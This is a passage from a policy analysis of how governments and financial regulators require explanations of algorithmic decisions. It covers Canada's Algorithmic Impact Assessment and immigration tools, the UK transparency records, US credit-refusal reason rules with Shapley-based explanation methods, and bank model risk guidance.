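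The answers show how much the level depends on a department's view of its own system. IRCC gave the effects on applicants' rights, dignity, health and finances the minimum of one point each because its tools only approve people. Yet it also described the stakes as very high, and applicants whom the tools don't classify as routine presumably wait longer. Benefits can raise the score as well as harms. PSPC gave its assistant an extra point for a "moderate" effect on health because it expected staff to have less repetitive work and less stress.

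Scores from different versions of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show 30 points and Level I for one employment insurance tool but 27 points and Level II for another, probably because the maximum score changed between the two assessments. Kaye (2024) describes in *AI Governance on the Ground* how the Secretariat has repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring.

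At Level II, IRCC had to post a plain-language notice. Its announcement about a similar system for visitor visas gives an idea of what applicants learn from such a notice. IRCC (2022) told them that "advanced data analytics" would help officers sort and process every application from abroad, that officers would make the final decisions, and that the system would never refuse anyone, but not what might lead the system to treat an application as complex.

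If an officer refuses a permit, the five headings apply. IRCC's assessment already contains much of the material:

| Heading | What IRCC published |
|---|---|
| Role | The tools sort applications and approve eligibility in routine cases |
| Data | Application documents, medical results, and border, police and foreign government records |
| Criteria | Rules based on the eligibility requirements, which IRCC may keep secret |
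| Output | A category on a spreadsheet that officers see and the public cannot |
| Reasons | The officer's own, since only officers refuse applications |

IRCC gave the least information under the two headings that matter most for understanding how the tools treated an applicant. Under the criteria heading, it wrote that it checks the quality of applicants' data and vets the rules for relevance and bias, but it did not name any rule. It kept the rules secret to protect the immigration system, which is a reasonable concern if applicants could tailor their answers to them. The headings set out which subjects IRCC had to cover but not how much it had to disclose. Anyone can see what is missing, though, because IRCC had to publish its responses.

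### The 2025 amendments

The Treasury Board amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made systems more transparent, strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. The Secretariat also added more detailed questions to the assessment.

An earlier draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), gives more detail about explanations. It extended the notice requirement to Level I and required a published general explanation of every system. Individual explanations became shorter and focused on the reasons for a refusal, with a link to the general explanation for the rest. They had to give the main factors, such as "scoring or weights of certain factors", and describe how officers had used the system's output.

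The last of these would help work-permit applicants most, because an officer always makes the refusal and applicants need to know whether the tool's sorting affected the officer's judgement. IRCC trains officers not to let the sorting influence them, and regularly checks whether they reach the same positive findings as the tools. But those checks cannot show whether officers are harder on applications the tools label complex.

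The draft also required departments to record complaints and each time staff overrode a system, and it required the Secretariat to publish an annual summary of departments' reports. But it dropped the duty to release the government's own source code.

### How many systems have an assessment

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, found only 18 published assessments several years after they became compulsory. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, reported that the immigration department had published seven, all at Level II, which was more than any other department. It also reported that the department had a perfect score on the government's own measure of compliance. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa noted that departments' assessments are supposed to be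 available on the government's open data portal "(and some are)".

To know how many are missing, an outsider needs a list of the systems in use. Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems on 28 November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. About 39% of the systems, or 160, were in production, and 21% used personal information. If these traits were independent, about 34 systems would have both.

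The 18 assessments and the 160 systems in production are not directly comparable. The counts are from different years, and 86% of all registered systems are for internal use, including tools that search legal databases or draft text and make no decisions about people. Even the figure of 34 probably includes some systems that need no assessment. But the register is also incomplete. Officials compiled it from existing records, including the assessments themselves, and only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it.

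The Canadian immigration department's *Uses of technology across the department* describes nine tools that automate part of a decision, and eight of them have an assessment. The ninth processes electronic travel authorisations and can approve a traveller without an officer. It is exempt because the department built it before assessments became compulsory. The only other tool on the list that could give final approval was a temporary measure for Ukrainians.

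The same page lists nine tools that assign applications to officers. Four have assessments and four are marked "not required", because IRCC holds that a tool needs an assessment only if it makes or recommends a decision. But the directive also covers "a related assessment about a client", and IRCC decides whether sorting a client's file counts as one. At IRCC, then, the gaps come mostly from an exemption for older systems and the department's own reading of the scope. Other departments may have failed to complete their assessments, but the totals cannot show that.

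### The UK's transparency records

The UK government began its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 as a voluntary scheme. Each record publicly describes one tool. It has a short summary for general readers and a more technical part covering the tool's purpose, who is responsible for it, how staff use it, the data and model it relies on, and its risks. The standard has no equivalent of Canada's levels, so a chatbot and a fraud detector have the same template.

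Since 2024, according to the ICO's assessment of its draft guidance, central government departments and their agencies have had to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. By November 2025 the register listed more than 100 systems, including tools for scoring fraud risk in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and for choosing whom to investigate for tax.

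Compliance is hard to judge from that total alone, which would be impressive if departments ran 120 such tools but poor if they ran 1,000. The effect of making records compulsory is also unclear, because government use of AI was growing quickly over the same period and even a voluntary register would probably have gained entries. The kinds of tool listed are slightly better evidence of that effect. Departments have little reason to volunteer information about fraud detectors, so those records may owe more to the obligation than records for chatbots do.

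Canada's assessments were compulsory almost from the start, but few appeared, which suggests that obligation alone is not enough. A duty to publish is hard to enforce when nobody outside the department knows the system exists. Parliament, journalists or auditors could find missing records more easily if each government kept a full list of its systems and linked each entry to its assessment or record, as Scassa suggested for Canada.

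### A public record and a personal explanation

A claimant flagged by the Universal Credit model could learn from the record that the government uses such a model, but not what her own score was, which facts about her raised it, or whether any of them were wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, expects its fraud-detection systems to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, and it is unlikely to publish anything that would help fraudsters avoid detection.

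Canada's register has the same limit. Das and colleagues found that 24% of entries did not specify what data the system used, and that entries rarely described how staff learned to use a system or when they could overrule it. They concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". The register does not explain individual decisions, but Canada's directive requires that a refused applicant receive an explanation of her own case. The UK standard has no such requirement, so a British claimant has to rely on data protection law.

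Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, help explain why people need both explanations of decisions and ways to contest them. They interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, recruited from European universities and public institutions. Each expert sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. The experts then considered an algorithm that France's family benefits agency uses to detect welfare fraud, from the viewpoints of the agency and a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged.

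The experts distinguished a description of how a system reached a result from a justification for the agency's use of the system. The claimant needs the description to show that her income figure is wrong. But if the system unfairly targets poorer households, correcting her figure will not help anyone else. Campaigners or claimants acting together would need to challenge the policy, and they can start with a public record. If that record covers only the technology, they will not learn from it why the agency thinks the system is justified.

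### Who interprets a general requirement

Schmude and colleagues report that the experts could not identify who should make a general duty to explain concrete. The job was not clearly assigned between the EU, national authorities and the public institutions that use the systems, and policymakers, standards bodies, data protection authorities and developers all had a share of it. Some experts expected technical standards to settle who does what, but questioned how anyone would enforce them. One, who had helped to draft the EU's early AI guidelines, described lawyers debating whether an application counted as high-risk when the point had been to protect people.

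The finding is about the EU, and the AI Act was new at the time. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and none of the interviews tested an explanation on a real claimant. But the finding fits the earlier cases. British employers made no one responsible for the interpretation, and the CJEU took years to interpret "logic involved" because nobody else had the authority to settle it.

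In Canada, the Secretariat interprets the general requirement by writing the headings, and a senior official in each department is responsible for filling them in. But these officials still have to judge which systems are in scope, how serious the effects are and what to keep secret. IRCC's answers were weakest on these three points, all of which affect how much work a department has to do. An outside expert reviews systems at Level II and above, but not those a department has placed at Level I or outside the directive.

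### Grading by impact or by sector

The Canadian directive is the best evidence so far that one framework can give specific instructions across many fields. Officials in immigration, employment insurance and pay all complete the same questionnaire, and can look up in a table whether to send an individual explanation and what it must cover. Outsiders can check much of this in published documents.

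The levels change how much scrutiny a system receives, but they affect individual explanations less than they seem to. In the 2023 version, these explanations had the same headings at Levels II, III and IV. The published examples also cluster at Level II, including all seven that IRCC reported in 2023. Whether an applicant gets an explanation therefore depends mainly on whether the system is above Level I and whether the department refused her something.

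A decision's impact is also a poor guide to what its explanation should contain. Stroke diagnosis and selecting offenders for rehabilitation both have serious consequences, but the English citizens' juries cared far more about explanations in the offender case. A questionnaire that measured only the harm a mistake could do might put both systems at the same level and prescribe the same explanation.

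The five headings suit the Canadian government partly because its decisions follow a common pattern. Someone applies, an official checks the application against criteria in law, and the applicant can seek a review if refused. Departments also share an employer, have legal staff and answer to the same Secretariat. A shop or a small recruitment agency has none of these features, and may not have written down its reasons for preferring one person to another.

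Governments can therefore use a system's impact, instead of its sector, to decide how much oversight it needs. But what a refused applicant should be told depends on the criteria for the particular benefit or permit, and on how much of them a department can reveal without helping people cheat. IRCC could settle this for work permits by publishing the criteria it will always disclose, whatever the tool's impact level.

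## Credit refusals in the United States: a rule that requires specific reasons

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, under a rule much more detailed than the EU's phrase "logic involved". Regulators wrote those details with points-based scorecards in mind, so the move to machine learning tests whether a specific rule still works when the technology changes.

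### Who must be told, and by when

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed requirements, known as Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for them in 2011.

The duty has two main purposes. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and borrowers who know the reason can improve their credit or get a mistake corrected. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces these purposes to a 1976 Senate report and later court rulings.

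A lender must notify the applicant when it takes "adverse action", which means refusing an application, closing an account, worsening the terms of an existing account or declining to raise a credit limit. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the written notice must state the action taken, the lender's name and address, the ban on discrimination and the federal agency responsible for the lender. It must also either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has 30 days to answer, so the first letter can lawfully omit the reasons.

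Under the official comments on the regulation, the duty to give specific reasons applies whether the lender used a scoring system, a loan officer's judgement or both. If it used both, the reasons must come from the part of the process the applicant failed. An American lender therefore does not have to work out whether the duty applies by deciding if a person was meaningfully involved.

### What counts as a specific reason

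Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be "specific" and to indicate the "principal reason(s)." Under the rule, it is not enough for the lender to say that it followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
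- The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must give the real reason even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant. The example is "age of automobile".
- If a single fact such as a bankruptcy led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

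The last point limits what an applicant can learn. In the loan example, a notice that listed "debt", "missed payment" and "length of credit history" would probably comply even if it didn't tell her how much each one mattered.

Lenders can use sample forms instead of writing their own notices. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the federal text, contains ten. Four are for notices that give reasons, and one is for telling applicants they may ask for the reasons. The forms include a checklist of the reasons lenders most commonly consider, with a space for any other reason.

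A refused borrower may receive a second list in the same letter. If the lender used a credit score in its decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries. These factors explain the credit agency's score, while the reasons required by ECOA explain the lender's decision. The CFPB says that disclosing the score factors does not satisfy the duty to give the ECOA reasons. The two lists may well overlap without being identical.

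### Deriving the reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard sorts each fact about an applicant into a band and gives each band a number of points. The lender sets the points from past loans by comparing how common each band was among people who defaulted and people who repaid, and by considering how the facts relate to each other.

The official comments accept several ways of deriving reasons from an applicant's points. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the lender in the earlier example used a scorecard on which more points mean lower risk and the pass mark is 150. The figures are invented.

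| Factor | Her points | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Income | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Total | 110 | 160 | 50 |

The lender looks up her points, subtracts them from the averages and ranks the shortfalls. Debt comes first, then missed payments, then credit history. Income is not among the reasons because she scored above average on it. An examiner with the scorecard and the averages could repeat the calculation in a minute. It involves no estimates because the model simply adds up these points.

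### Deriving the reasons from a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model has no column of points to look up. The effect of debt may depend on income, on past payments and on a hundred other inputs, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation tool to work out something like points for each applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It is a relative of SHAP and works roughly as follows:

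1. Group the model's inputs into factors that a borrower would recognise, such as "missed payments".
2. Choose a reference, meaning a person or group to compare the applicant with.
3. Start from the reference's details, replace them with the applicant's one factor at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors and average the changes for each one.
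5. Rank the factors and put the largest on the notice.

The fourth step is necessary because the order affects the answer. Take only debt and missed payments, and suppose the model treats them partly as signs of the same trouble. If the lender switches debt first, the applicant's estimated risk rises by 6 percentage points, and the missed payment then adds 3. In the other order, the missed payment adds 5 and debt adds 4. Both orders add 9 in total, so the tool splits the difference:

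- debt: (6 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5
- missed payment: (3 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4

Four factors can be put in 24 orders, and the number grows quickly with more factors. But many orders pass through the same combinations of details, so the model needs fewer runs. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) needed only 64 model runs for six factors and one reference, so a lender with a few well-chosen factors can calculate the result exactly.

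### Choosing whom to compare her with

Two honest lenders can make different choices at the second step of the method. The breakdown so far compares the applicant with the average applicant, whose risk is 8%. A lender could instead compare her with the average applicant it approves. Suppose that person's risk is 5%, and that approved applicants rarely have a missed payment, earn more than she does and carry slightly more debt than applicants in general.

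| Factor | Compared with the average applicant (8%) | Compared with the average approved applicant (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | +5 | +4 |
| Missed payment | +4 | +5 |
| Short credit history | +3 | +3 |
| Income | −2 | +1 |
| Her score | 18% | 18% |

The model, her record and the refusal are the same in both columns, but the largest reason is debt in the first and the missed payment in the second. Her income counts in her favour in one column and against her in the other, so one lender might list it on the notice and the other could not.

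Both columns are correct because a reason for a refusal depends on an unstated comparison. "Why was she refused?" can mean "what makes her riskier than most people who apply?" or "what separates her from the people who got a loan?" Regulation B requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify which question they should answer, and the official comments don't require any one method. They suggest comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those whose total was "at or slightly above" the pass mark, and they accept any other method that gives substantially similar results to either one. At this lender, people near the pass mark have a risk just under 12%, so the average approved applicant, at 5%, is not quite the group the comments describe.

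The freedom suits lenders with different scoring systems, and it does little harm when the scorecard is short. The applicant has three or four adverse factors and the notice has room for four, so both lenders would list debt, the missed payment and the short credit history. The comments don't require lenders to rank them. The choice matters more for a model with hundreds of inputs, because the notice will leave out most factors.

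Sudjianto and Burakov found that even with the narrower comparison, the main reason can depend on which applicants are chosen for it. They simulated credit records and examined an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her card limits. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, late payments were the main reason for her score. Card borrowing became the main reason when they used only narrowly passing applicants with similar payment histories, who used 27% of their limits on average.

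Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the pass mark. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused someone it might have approved and to show her where she fell short, and comparing her with a very safe borrower is a poor way to do that. The Wells Fargo method allows a reference near the pass mark, but its published illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The paper's argument is persuasive, but it concerns good practice, since a lender that compares its applicants with the average of all applicants is following a method the comments name.

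### Inputs that overlap

Machine-learning models often use several versions of the same fact. A lender might include separate counts of payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. If the tool treats these as separate factors, it divides the points among them. In the second column above, the 5 points for the missed payment might become 2, 2 and 1, each ranking below debt (4) and credit history (3). A notice with two reasons would then leave out the missed payment, the largest factor, and a notice with four would include two near-duplicates.

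Grouping the inputs first, as in step one, solves most of this. But the lender has to run the calculation on the groups, because Sudjianto and Burakov show that adding up the separate results for each input does not generally give the same answer. Grouping also brings back some vagueness. If card limit, balance and the share of the limit in use form one group, the lender cannot tell from the group's score whether to write "balance too high" or "limit too low".

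Factors can also work in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The tool splits the 4 evenly between short history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But fixing either the short history or the card use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either factor on the notice. If the card-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

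Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that case but fail in the opposite one. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. No ranking handles both situations, and the rule doesn't specify which ranking to prefer.

### How well the tools work

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes the most thorough public test of these tools. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, worked with two Stanford professors to build four models for credit card lending. The simplest was a regression with just over 40 inputs, and the most complex was a neural network trained on several hundred. The team then applied tools from seven companies and several open-source ones to the models.

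The true explanation of a complex model is unknown, so the team could not check a tool's answer against it. Instead, they changed the inputs that each tool had identified as important for a refusal and observed the model's prediction. If the tool was right, these changes should move the prediction more than changes to randomly chosen inputs or to inputs closely related to the important ones.

The best tools passed, even on complex models. With the worst tools, changing the inputs they identified as important sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction, and had less effect than changing other inputs. The gap between good and bad tools was widest for the most complex models. Many tools based on SHAP did well and some did not, so a lender can learn little about a product's quality from the name of its method. Better tools also agreed with each other more often, especially once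 the team had grouped related inputs, although they still differed on the complex models.

These results are good evidence that a lender can derive reasons from a complex model and that it needs to test its tool before trusting it. FinRegLab built the models itself, so the results do not show how carefully lenders choose or test the tools they use on real applicants. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation were among the funders, but FinRegLab still reported that some commercial products failed.

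The test also relies on one view of what makes an explanation accurate. Shanklin and colleagues compared three common measures. The first tests whether the importance scores predict how the result changes when the inputs change. The second keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and tests whether the result stays the same. The third removes those inputs and tests whether the result changes. The researchers showed that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. FinRegLab's method is closest to the third measure. A lender could sincerely report that its tool had passed an accuracy test, and an examiner using another test could find that it had failed.

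Reasons can also change when a lender retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) treats this as a compliance risk, since a borrower could get different reasons from two versions of the same system. Lenders can check for the problem as the study did, by training the model many times from different random starting points (the study used 100) and comparing the feature rankings.

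### What borrowers make of the notices

The evidence on whether borrowers understand the notices is weak. CNNMoney (2014) reported a survey of 200 lenders by the credit-scoring company VantageScore Solutions, in which more than 75% worried that consumers did not understand the disclosures and only 10% said their customers understood the reason codes well. The survey is old, and it measures lenders' opinions of their customers. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions* describes a more recent survey of 2,199 US cardholders, but the 63% includes people whose limits had gone up, who would not have received a notice. Neither survey gave borrowers a notice and asked what it meant.

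*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which participants tried to spot errors in credit decisions made with an algorithm. In some cases the algorithm had used wrong data, and in others its logic was flawed. The type of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, and the effect depended on the type of error. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but flawed logic easier to challenge, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA.

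The first of those results is a problem for proposals to improve American notices by adding information, because one purpose of the notices is to help people catch wrong data. However, the participants were not borrowers checking their own records after a refusal. Someone who has never missed a payment should recognise a false "missed payment" more easily than a stranger would.

More detail can also mislead borrowers. FinRegLab imagines a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice that named both the late payments and the size of the mortgage would be more accurate, but the borrower might respond by paying down the mortgage and falling behind on other loans.

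### Ticking the nearest box

The sample forms save lenders effort, but they also make it tempting for a lender whose model relies on an unusual factor to tick the closest printed reason. The letter then looks compliant but leads the borrower to try to fix the wrong problem.

The CFPB addressed this and a related problem in two circulars, which are policy statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Circular 2022-03, on lenders that could not explain their own models, concluded that the duty to give specific reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying its system is too complicated to understand. If a model's complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons, the lender may not use it for credit decisions. A footnote added that post-hoc explanation tools only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate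 their accuracy, which may not be possible for the least interpretable models.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) turned to the checklist. Ticking a printed reason is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal cause of the refusal. Otherwise the lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason. The CFPB gave examples:

| What the lender relied on | What would probably not be enough | What the notice should say |
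|---|---|---|
| References from banks only | "Insufficient credit references" | "Insufficient bank references" |
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" | That the profession was the reason |
| Where a cardholder shops | "Purchasing history" | Details such as the type of shop or goods |

The last example has a precedent. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit, a card company, had cut people's credit after they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer told only about her "purchasing history" could not have guessed that these purchases were the reason.

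Part of this rule works like a principle, because "specific" has no fixed meaning. A lender using shopping data, for example, has to decide whether to name the kind of shop, the neighbourhood or the item. The regulation settles some cases by treating reasons such as "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as insufficient, and the 2023 circular settled a few more, but examiners and courts have to decide the rest.

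### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars. The notice, in the Federal Register (2025), covered guidance going back to 2011, a total of 67 documents according to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). These also included a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and an opinion that the duty to give reasons extends to existing accounts.

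The CFPB gave three reasons for withdrawing the guidance documents. It now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the cost of compliance. It had less need for guidance because it was cutting its own enforcement to what the law required. And it said nobody was entitled to rely on documents that had never been binding. It also said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that in its notice the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents.

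The CFPB amended Regulation B itself a year later. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April and in effect from 21 July, removed the "effects test", under which a borrower could challenge a neutral-looking lending criterion because it disadvantaged a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the sample forms or the section on notices.

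What remains of the circulars' message depends on where each part of it came from:

| Requirement | Source | Position since the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice within 30 days | Regulation | Still binding |
| "Failed to reach the score" is not a reason | Regulation | Still binding |
| Reasons must be the factors actually scored | Official comments | Still in force |
| Ticking the closest box is not enough | Official comments on the forms | Still in force |
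| Complexity is no defence | 2022 circular, reasoning from the regulation | Circular withdrawn, but the reasoning is open to any court or regulator |
| Lenders must validate post-hoc tools | 2022 circular | Withdrawn, though hard to avoid if the reasons must be accurate |
| Examples on professions and shopping | 2023 circular | Withdrawn |

Most of the circulars' substance therefore survives, because the CFPB had mainly been applying existing text to new technology. With the withdrawal, lenders lost the parts they most needed for machine learning, which were the warning about explanation tools and the worked examples of what "specific" means for unusual data. Vague or false reasons are still unlawful, so a lender that ignored the circulars today would be relying on not being checked.

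That may be a reasonable risk in some places. The CFPB said it would not prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. But, as it acknowledged in the withdrawal notice, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators can still act. Borrowers have also sued over credit refusal notices since at least the 1980s.

Changing the regulation also took more work than ending the circulars. The CFPB ended the circulars with a single notice that took effect on the day of publication. To change the regulation, it had to publish a proposal in November 2025, deal with about 64,500 comments and wait 90 days after publishing the final version. Detail in a binding text takes longer to write and remove, which protected the notice duty in 2025 but has also kept the regulation's worked methods tied to scorecards. Britain's 2020 guidance has no similarly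 detailed binding text behind it. If the ICO withdrew the guidance, the duties in data protection law would remain, but the advice on what an explanation should contain would be lost.

The 2026 changes did not alter the notice, but they narrowed the discrimination claims it can support. Suppose a lender tells a woman that it refused her credit because of her profession, and the criterion mostly excludes women. Before July 2026, she could have argued under Regulation B that its effect was discriminatory. Now she would have to show that the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for sex, intending to disadvantage women. In either case, the notice would give her a starting point only if the reason it stated was true.

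## Banking: broad principles applied by a sector supervisor

American lenders must give a refused applicant specific reasons, while bank supervisors want the bank itself to understand the model used in the decision. Supervisors have dealt with models for longer than most regulators have dealt with AI, and they rely mainly on broad principles. Banking can therefore show what a principle comes to mean after specialists have worked with it for years.

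### Five principles for every regulator

In March 2023 the UK government published a White Paper on AI that set out five principles rather than proposing new law, and left each existing regulator to interpret them in its own field. One principle is "appropriate transparency and explainability". The others are that AI systems should be safe and secure, that they should treat people fairly, that organisations should answer for the systems they use, and that people should be able to challenge a result and have mistakes corrected.

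The UK government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024) suggested that regulators tell firms that an appropriate level of explainability builds trust, and that they encourage developers and users of AI to take "appropriate transparency and explainability measures". It added that the other four principles depend on the explainability principle, since people need some account of a decision before they can contest it.

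The government wrote this advice for regulators, who were free to ignore it because the principles were voluntary. A bank could not work out from it what to record about a model, and the government did not intend banks to use it that way. The government encouraged regulators to promote understanding rather than set out step-by-step processes. It also accepted that a regulator whose rules apply to any technology might not need to add anything if those rules already covered the risks of AI.

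The replies differed accordingly. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and insurers, answered in a joint letter. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, published an "AI Update" that matched its existing rules to the five principles. Four health bodies already ran a joint advice service for developers and buyers of AI, and the ICO had its 2020 guidance on explanations. The same phrase about explainability has thus led to a statutory code in data protection, which the ICO is now writing, but to almost no new text in banking.

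### What became of the plan

The 2024 guidance was the first of three planned phases. A more detailed version was due by summer 2024, with joint guidance from several regulators to follow. The Conservative government lost the election that July, and the government's website now attributes the first phase to the previous administration.

On 28 January 2026, ministers asked financial regulators for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI and for annual reports on how supervision supports innovation and growth, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Bank and the PRA replied in April that they would build on their existing principles for model risk (regalert.today, *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI*, 2026). MPs on the Treasury Committee thought the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, but Breeden (2026) rejected that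 description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

The White Paper's five principles still have no legal force, and regulators now mostly have to answer questions about adoption. Explainability has a practical meaning in British banking because of model risk supervision, an older practice that owes little to the White Paper. The PRA published its model risk principles in May 2023, two months after the White Paper, but they resemble American guidance from 2011.

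### What a bank does with a model

Model risk is the danger of losses or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how to manage it in a letter known as SR 11-7. The PRA's equivalent, SS1/23, applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Neither document prescribes a modelling technique, but both expect a bank to do four things, each of which raises questions that are hard to answer if nobody can explain the model.

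| Activity | What the bank does | Where explainability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its models, what each is for and how risky it is | The PRA counts a lack of explainability as something that makes a model complex, and so riskier |
| Validation | Has people other than the developers test the design, the results and later performance | Testers need to know why the model produces its results before they can call the design sound |
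| Independent challenge | Gives experts the independence and standing to question a model and force changes | The developers have to be able to answer |
| Documentation | Records the theory, assumptions, logic and limits | A competent reader has to be able to follow how the model works |

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six such documents from five countries. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, although many provisions across the six assumed it. Under SR 11-7, for example, staff who used a model were expected to be able to question its assumptions when the results did not seem to make sense.

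An invented example shows how this works. A bank replaces its simple loan model with a machine-learning one and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 12%. The validator takes a typical applicant, changes only the number of missed payments, and records the model's estimates:

| Missed payments | Estimated chance of failing to repay |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| One | 10% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three or more | 9% |

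The model would refuse an applicant with two missed payments but accept her if she missed a third. When the validator asks why, the developers discover that the bank used to lend to people with three or more missed payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and that those loans were usually repaid. The model had no data on guarantees.

Comparing the model's predictions with past loans would not have revealed the problem, because those predictions were accurate. The errors would have started when the bank used the model on people without a guarantor. The validator caught the fault because they had a general explanation of the model's behaviour and knew enough about lending to find that behaviour odd. The guidance calls this checking "conceptual soundness". The phrase would mean little to a recruitment agency, but in a large bank it has acquired a meaning through years of argument between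 developers, validators and examiners over particular models.

This gives banking something like the shared training that helped Australia's nursing-home inspectors agree. It also does well on the checking test, because an examiner can ask for the validator's table, the question and the developers' answer. However, none of it requires the bank to tell an applicant anything. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that model risk guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect.

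### The American rewrite of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the four activities but is less prescriptive about them. Much of it describes what "sound practice" involves, and it presents the inventory as something banks commonly keep. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules.

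The agencies also state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of models amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who objects to a bank's validation work therefore has to show why it is unsafe or unsound, and cannot just cite the guidance.

Explainability gets one brief mention. Where it is impractical to evaluate a model's theory, validators may find it more practical to use "interpretability measures", or to compare the model with others. In the missed-payments example, comparison would be the weaker method, because a second machine-learning model trained on the same loans could easily learn the same false pattern and appear to confirm it.

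The agencies left out generative AI, such as large language models, and AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. Leung (2026) reports in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* that they planned a separate request for information on AI model risk. Meanwhile, each bank has to decide through its own governance what controls these systems need. A bank that used a language model to read statements and recommend refusals would have the least supervisory guidance for the kind of system that is hardest to explain.

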